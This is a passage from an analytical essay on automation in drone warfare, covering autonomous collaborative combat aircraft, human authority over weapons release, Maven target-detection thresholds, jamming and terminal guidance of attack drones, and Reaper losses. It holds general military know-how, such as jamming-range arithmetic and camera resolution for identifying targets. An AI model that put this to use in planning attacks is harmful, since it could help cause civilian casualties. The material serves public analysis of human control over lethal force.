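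He also cites a New York Times investigation of 103 air strikes in Iraq, which found that one in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Crewed aircraft flew many of the missions in that war, so we can infer little from the figure about drones in particular. But it supports the claim that similar errors occur with other aircraft, and it suggests that official counts for any kind of aircraft may be far too low.

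Investigating only strikes that went wrong also leaves out the successes. Suppose pilots overrule their screeners before 50 strikes, and the screeners turn out to have been right once. An investigator who sees only that case will conclude that overruling them is reckless. Someone who examined all 50 might find that the pilots usually had good reasons, or that there were several more mistakes nobody had reported. Even the full 50 would not include the strikes that Campo's interviewees say they stopped.

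Shortly before the Kabul strike, another Reaper attacked a man whom officials called an Islamic State planner in Nangarhar province, and McKenzie described the result as "very successful". According to an account Gregory quotes, the people watching the video waited until the man's wife and children had left the compound. If that is true, they showed patience that those who carried out the Kabul strike did not. But the day after the Nangarhar strike, the Pentagon declined to say more about who had died, so outsiders could not check the account.

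## Automation in recent tests and combat: flying, video analysis and final approach

In the strikes at Uruzgan, Sangin and Kabul, people interpreted the video and aimed the weapons. Software now does part of that work. It also does nearly all the flying in the newest American combat drones, so their operators do a different job from a Reaper crew.

### Jets that fly themselves

A collaborative combat aircraft is an uncrewed jet that flies itself and receives tasks from a person in a fighter or on the ground. In June 2026 the US Air Force ordered two types into production, the FQ-42A Dark Merlin from General Atomics and the FQ-44A Fury from Anduril. (The prototypes are called the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A.) At that point it planned to have more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade (Trevithick, 2026, *USAF Orders Both General Atomics’ FQ-42 And Anduril’s FQ-44 Into Production*). Three months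 later it wanted at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*).

Anduril chose not to put a stick and throttle in a control station. Operators instead give what the Air Force calls intent-based commands, which state a task and leave the method to the software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026) explains that mission software turns a person's basic directions into specific manoeuvres, while flight software handles the basics of flying.

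If a pilot tells a Fury to intercept an aircraft to the north, the mission software picks the heading, height, speed and direction of approach. The flight software works out how to move the control surfaces and limits any turn that would overstress the airframe. The pilot makes one decision where a Reaper pilot would make dozens. Such an order can also arrive a second late without much harm, unlike a steering correction.

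The drawback is that the pilot may not know what the aircraft will do next. At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, testers flew an F-15E and an F-16 with two uncrewed XQ-58s against two opponents beyond visual range. They wanted to learn how much a pilot could manage while also directing autonomous aircraft, and they produced recommendations on how the cockpit should show the software's status and next action, according to Aerospace America (2026).

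Pilots could find the aircraft harder to predict when its software changes, because the same Fury might respond differently to the same order from one month to the next. On one flight in February 2026, a Fury ran the same set of tests first with Hivemind, mission software from Shield AI, and then with Anduril's own software. The Air Force wants to be able to switch software and owns the technical standard that makes this possible. It plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027 but can license software from any of six companies over six years.

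The contracts do give operators some influence, because their feedback affects how much the Air Force pays for the software. This should reward software that pilots find useful. It may reward software less if it often pauses for their input, which could irritate pilots even when the pauses are warranted.

### A crash and a first flight under an F-22's direction

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The company changed the software, and test flights resumed on 21 May. An operator who assigns tasks to an aircraft can do little about an error like this, which was under the control of the people who wrote and tested the autopilot.

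The company's president, David Alexander, said its standard autopilot had flown 9.3 million hours, but the new one it had designed for hard manoeuvres had made only about 43 flights. Trimble (2026), in *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, quotes him as saying that the customer wanted to move quickly. Forty-three flights are too few to estimate reliability precisely. If the crash was one of them, the record is compatible with a true crash rate anywhere from below 0.1 per cent to about 12 per cent. The fix presumably lowered the rate, but measuring by how much will take many more flights.

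While General Atomics investigated, airmen who were neither engineers nor test pilots operated the Fury at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators* reports that their work on daily flights included inspecting the aircraft, loading weapons, starting the automatic taxi and take-off, and giving the aircraft tasks in the air. Anduril says the operators and maintainers learned their jobs within a week. A week is plausibly enough to learn to start a take-off, but it is a short time to learn how mission software behaves when a plan goes wrong.

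In early October an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A in flight for the first time. The Air Force says the pilot gave the aircraft "high-level tactical directives" and its software carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). A year earlier, General Atomics had paid for a similar demonstration, in which an F-22 pilot used a tablet to control an older drone. The October flight shows that a pilot can direct one aircraft when there is no enemy. Whether a pilot can supervise several while under fire is a much harder question. It is pressing because the Air Force has roughly 180 F-22s and will pair the new aircraft only with them at first, so the planned 500 would come to nearly three for each.

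### What a pilot authorises

The U.S. Air Force announced on 15 July 2026 that a YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120, a radar-guided air-to-air missile, at a digital target over the Mojave Desert. The test showed that the aircraft could release the missile in flight. Because the target was digital, the test could not show whether anyone would have identified a real one correctly.

Official statements are ambiguous about who decides to fire. The U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing* (February 2026) says that "a human retains authority over weapons release decisions", but the sentence begins "Throughout development and testing", so read literally it does not cover combat. The July announcement, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, goes further and says that these aircraft will not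 employ weapons autonomously and that the decision to release a weapon belongs exclusively to a human operator. But in the same announcement General Dale White, who manages the programme, says the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

The two July statements are compatible if the pilot decides to attack and the software then handles the steps of firing. How much that leaves to the software depends on the parameters. Here are three arrangements in which somebody could say that a human retained authority:

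| What the pilot approves | What the software settles |
|---|---|
| One shot at one aircraft, now | The steps of the launch |
| An attack on one aircraft within the next minute | The position and moment of firing |
| Attacks on any hostile aircraft in an area for ten minutes | The targets, the order and the moment |

The promise not to employ weapons autonomously seems to exclude the third, which would make the aircraft an autonomous weapon under the description adopted in the United Nations talks. The second is harder to judge because the situation can change quickly after an approval is given. Two jets flying towards each other at 900 kilometres an hour each close the gap by 30 kilometres a minute. If the approval is still valid a minute later, the target might have turned for home by then, or an airliner might have entered the missile's path.

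None of the statements specifies how long an approval lasts, what the pilot must know before giving it, how many requests one pilot may handle at a time, or what happens if the link fails between approval and firing. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Borger, who works on the programme, told a conference that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires humans to remain in control of lethal decisions. His description is stronger than the directive's wording, "appropriate levels of human judgment".

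In testing, Borger said, operators confirm that a target is hostile and authorise the release, though software may identify threats and recommend attacks. Major Trent McMullen, who leads the Eglin tests, said his team requires the software to get permission before every simulated shot, even when it has learned its tactics by trial and error. This is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, provided the software does not fire if it gets no answer. McMullen also wants pilots to be able to ask the software after a flight why it acted as it did, as they would ask a colleague. The panel acknowledged that opaque models make this difficult and that an enemy might fake messages on the link.

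### Software that watches the video

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Developers train detection software on pictures in which people have drawn boxes around objects and labelled them. The software draws its own boxes on new video, each with a label and a score, and shows the user only those that score above a threshold. Other software links the boxes from frame to frame so that it can follow a truck along a road.

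Someone has to set the threshold, and the choice greatly affects screeners. Suppose a day's video contains 10,000 objects, 20 of them weapons. At a low threshold, the software finds 90 per cent of the weapons but also flags 1 per cent of the other objects. At a high threshold, it finds 60 per cent of the weapons and flags only 0.05 per cent of the other objects.

| Threshold | Weapons found | Weapons missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
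|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 18 | 2 | 100 | 15% |
| High | 12 | 8 | 5 | 71% |

With the low threshold, screeners spend most of their time dismissing rakes and pipes, and may start to dismiss rifles as well. With the high threshold, they will probably come to trust the alerts, and the screen will not flag the eight missed weapons. The better setting depends on the purpose. A convoy looking for ambushes might want the low threshold, while a cell choosing people to attack should worry more about false alarms. A low threshold is better for detecting children, since missing a child is far worse than taking a needless second look.

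Published measurements of detection accuracy are scarce and rather old. In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven's accuracy was about 60 per cent, and below 30 per cent in snow. Detection software has almost certainly improved since then, but the drop in snow is a warning that a good average can hide very poor performance in conditions that were rare in the training pictures.

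Even the 2024 version saved a lot of time. An officer in the corps told Bloomberg that he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it, which cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reports that about 20 people using Maven could match a targeting cell of some 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The comparison comes from exercises, where mistakes that a larger cell might have caught do not kill anyone. Central Command has also used Maven in combat. Its chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, told Bloomberg that the software had helped to find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria on 2 February 2024.

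Screeners who used to watch all the video now mostly check the boxes that software draws on it. This should help during long, uneventful hours when people's attention drifts, since boredom does not affect software. It could also prevent some communication failures. At Uruzgan, a box around a small figure on everyone's screen would have been harder to omit from a radio call than a line in a chat room.

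Video analysis software would have helped less in the Kabul strike that killed Zemari Ahmadi. It might well have flagged the child in the courtyard, which could have stopped the strike, but it could not have corrected the mistake about his car. Even if a detector had correctly labelled every container he loaded, the strike cell could still have believed that they held explosives. People still have to decide what an object means, who somebody is and whether a family is indoors, and they may now have 45 seconds to do so.

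### How jamming cuts the link before impact

In Ukraine, jamming often breaks a small attack drone's link just as the drone reaches its target. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so as the drone flies from its operator toward the target, the operator's signal fades and the signal from a jammer on the target gets stronger.

If the operator and the jammer transmit with equal power, the ratio of the jammer's signal to the operator's at the drone is:

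*J/S* = *D*² / *r*²

Here *D* is the distance from the drone to the operator and *r* the distance from the drone to the jammer. Suppose the drone's receiver can pick out commands when the jammer's signal is up to 100 times as strong as the operator's. The link fails once *r* is less than a tenth of *D*. For an operator five kilometres away, the link fails 500 metres from the target. A jammer with four times the power doubles that distance to a kilometre.

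A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 18 seconds to cover 500 metres. In that time a truck doing 50 kilometres an hour moves 250 metres, so a drone that flies straight on will usually miss. Terrain can cause the same problem without jamming, because a drone that dives behind a hill or a row of houses loses its line of sight to the operator.

In *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025), Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimate that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian first-person-view drones fail to reach their targets. The causes include jamming, faulty parts, bad weather and inexperienced pilots. Even so, these and other small drones caused most of the damage to Russian equipment at the time.

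### Cable or onboard guidance

Some drones avoid jamming by replacing the radio link with a glass fibre that unwinds from a spool on the drone. Jammers cannot affect the fibre, hills do not block the signal, and the picture stays clear until impact. Light takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to travel along 20 kilometres of fibre, so the cable adds practically no delay. Russia introduced these drones in 2024 and used them heavily in early 2025 against the road that supplied Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region. Ukraine soon fielded many of its own.

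A spool of ten kilometres of fibre-optic cable weighs roughly a kilogram, which the drone could otherwise carry as explosive or battery. The cable can snag on trees or break in a sharp turn, and the drone can fly no farther than the cable reaches.

The other solution is for software on the drone to fly the final approach without a radio link. The operator flies towards the target, marks it on the screen and hands over control. The software then stores the marked part of the picture, looks for the closest match in each new frame and steers to keep that match in the centre.

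Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reports that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of these ranges, a unit would need about seven ordinary drones per hit but fewer than one and a half guided ones, so a guided drone could cost five times as much without raising the cost per hit. These figures are estimates from an American think tank's study, not results from a controlled trial, and crews may well save guided drones for good targets, which would raise their hit rate. But even half the reported improvement would be a strong reason to buy them.

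In 2025 the company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. Ukraine's government said the country produced around two million drones in 2024, so the order would have equipped less than 2% of that number. At that time, people still steered most attack drones all the way to the target. The number of drones with automated guidance has probably grown considerably since.

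| | Fibre-optic cable | Onboard guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's last decision | Just before impact | When marking the target |
| Calling off the attack | Possible until the end | Impossible once the link fails |
| Typical failure | The cable snags or breaks | The software follows the wrong thing |
| Range | The length of the cable | The drone's battery |

The operator has to recognise the target by the time they mark it. A cheap first-person-view camera may cover 120 degrees with 640 pixels. At 500 metres each pixel spans about 2.7 metres, so a truck seen from behind is roughly one pixel wide, and the operator cannot tell an army truck from an ambulance. Flying closer to see better takes the aircraft into the jammed area. With a 30-degree lens and 1,280 pixels, the same truck is 14 pixels wide at the same distance, which by Johnson's figures gives an even chance of identifying its type.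 The choice of camera therefore strongly affects whether the operator can recognise the target before marking it.

The operator of a drone with good optics does lose control, but only briefly. The operator has already chosen one particular truck, and 18 seconds leaves limited time for the scene to change, though a bus could still pull up beside the truck. Software that searches for another truck after losing the first would be a much bigger step, because it would turn the drone into an autonomous weapon, perhaps with no change to the hardware.

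Jamming makes an ordinary radio link useless for the last few hundred metres of the approach, and no policy can change that. Armed forces can still choose what to replace it with, and one of the two common replacements lets the operator see more clearly and stop the attack later than radio did. This counts against the determinist view that each new difficulty further reduces the operator's role.

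There are fewer options at longer distances, because a Reaper or a drone that flies hundreds of kilometres cannot trail a cable. These aircraft can use a link that is harder to jam, abandon the attack when the link fails, or rely on software to finish it. According to Trevithick, the Pentagon announced in May 2026 that it would install Hivemind on LUCAS, its cheap one-way attack drone, so that several could operate as a swarm. Such a swarm could still be limited to attacking places that people chose before launch, but that depends on rules and programming, not on jamming.

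### Reaper losses and crews for a larger fleet

The war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026 has shown how vulnerable Reapers are to air defences. Unnamed officials said the United States had lost at least 45 by mid-August, about a quarter of its fleet, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military has lost roughly 25% of its Reaper drones* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) also gives a total of 45, but its figure is from June and goes back to 2017, combining 28 Reapers lost over Iran with 17 drones shot down by the Houthis in Yemen.

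One of the officials said that some of the Reapers crashed after their data links failed. A Reaper that loses its link is supposed to fly its emergency mission, so the lost link alone doesn't explain a crash. Enemy fire, false navigation signals or an outdated emergency route might explain the crashes, but the official gave no numbers or details.

By May the Air Force had about 135 Reapers left. It was still maintaining 56 round-the-clock patrols with fewer than two and a half aircraft for each, according to Air Force Times (2026). It can't simply order more, because the production line has closed and would take two to three years to restart, according to a congressional research report described in *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans* (Stassis, 2026).

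The Air Force has decided to replace the MQ-9 Reaper with a cheaper aircraft, the Massed Modular Aircraft. It will build the new aircraft "with the expectation that some will be lost in combat", according to an official notice quoted by Breaking Defense (2026). DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026) gives a target price of about $10 million without sensors or weapons, compared with $30 million to $50 million for a fully equipped Reaper. The Air Force first planned for at least 180 aircraft, but within weeks it wanted 500. It has since picked seven companies to develop designs, according to Singsit's *Seven firms tapped for USAF uncrewed aircraft prototype design* (2026).

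A cheaper aircraft could help or hurt its operators. Sensors account for much of a Reaper's price, and the Air Force wants to be able to leave the best ones off in dangerous airspace. Crews would then know less about what they were aiming at. But if losing the aircraft is an acceptable risk, a crew can also fly closer, stay longer and wait for children to leave a courtyard.

The larger problem is finding enough people. The notice from the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, lists the ability of one operator to control many aircraft among the secondary features sought, behind payload, range and low cost. It does not specify how many aircraft one operator should control. The office has also offered a $100 million prize for software that turns a commander's speech, text or touch into tasks for whole fleets.

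One person can supervise four of the new aircraft during quiet surveillance, but any aircraft that may strike needs its own pilot and sensor operator.

| Aircraft with their own crew | People in those crews | Supervisors | Total per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200, as with the Reaper today | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 20, on a quiet day | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| 100, in a major battle | 200 | 25 | 225 |

An air force that staffed for the quiet day would be 140 people short in the battle. The remaining aircraft could wait until someone was free, which would waste them when commanders want them most, or one person could approve strikes for several aircraft at once. Commanders under pressure will be tempted to let one person approve several. The table also leaves out the screeners, who would have 200 videos to watch instead of 56. No air force is likely to find that many analysts, so only detection software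 would monitor most of the video until something triggered an alert.
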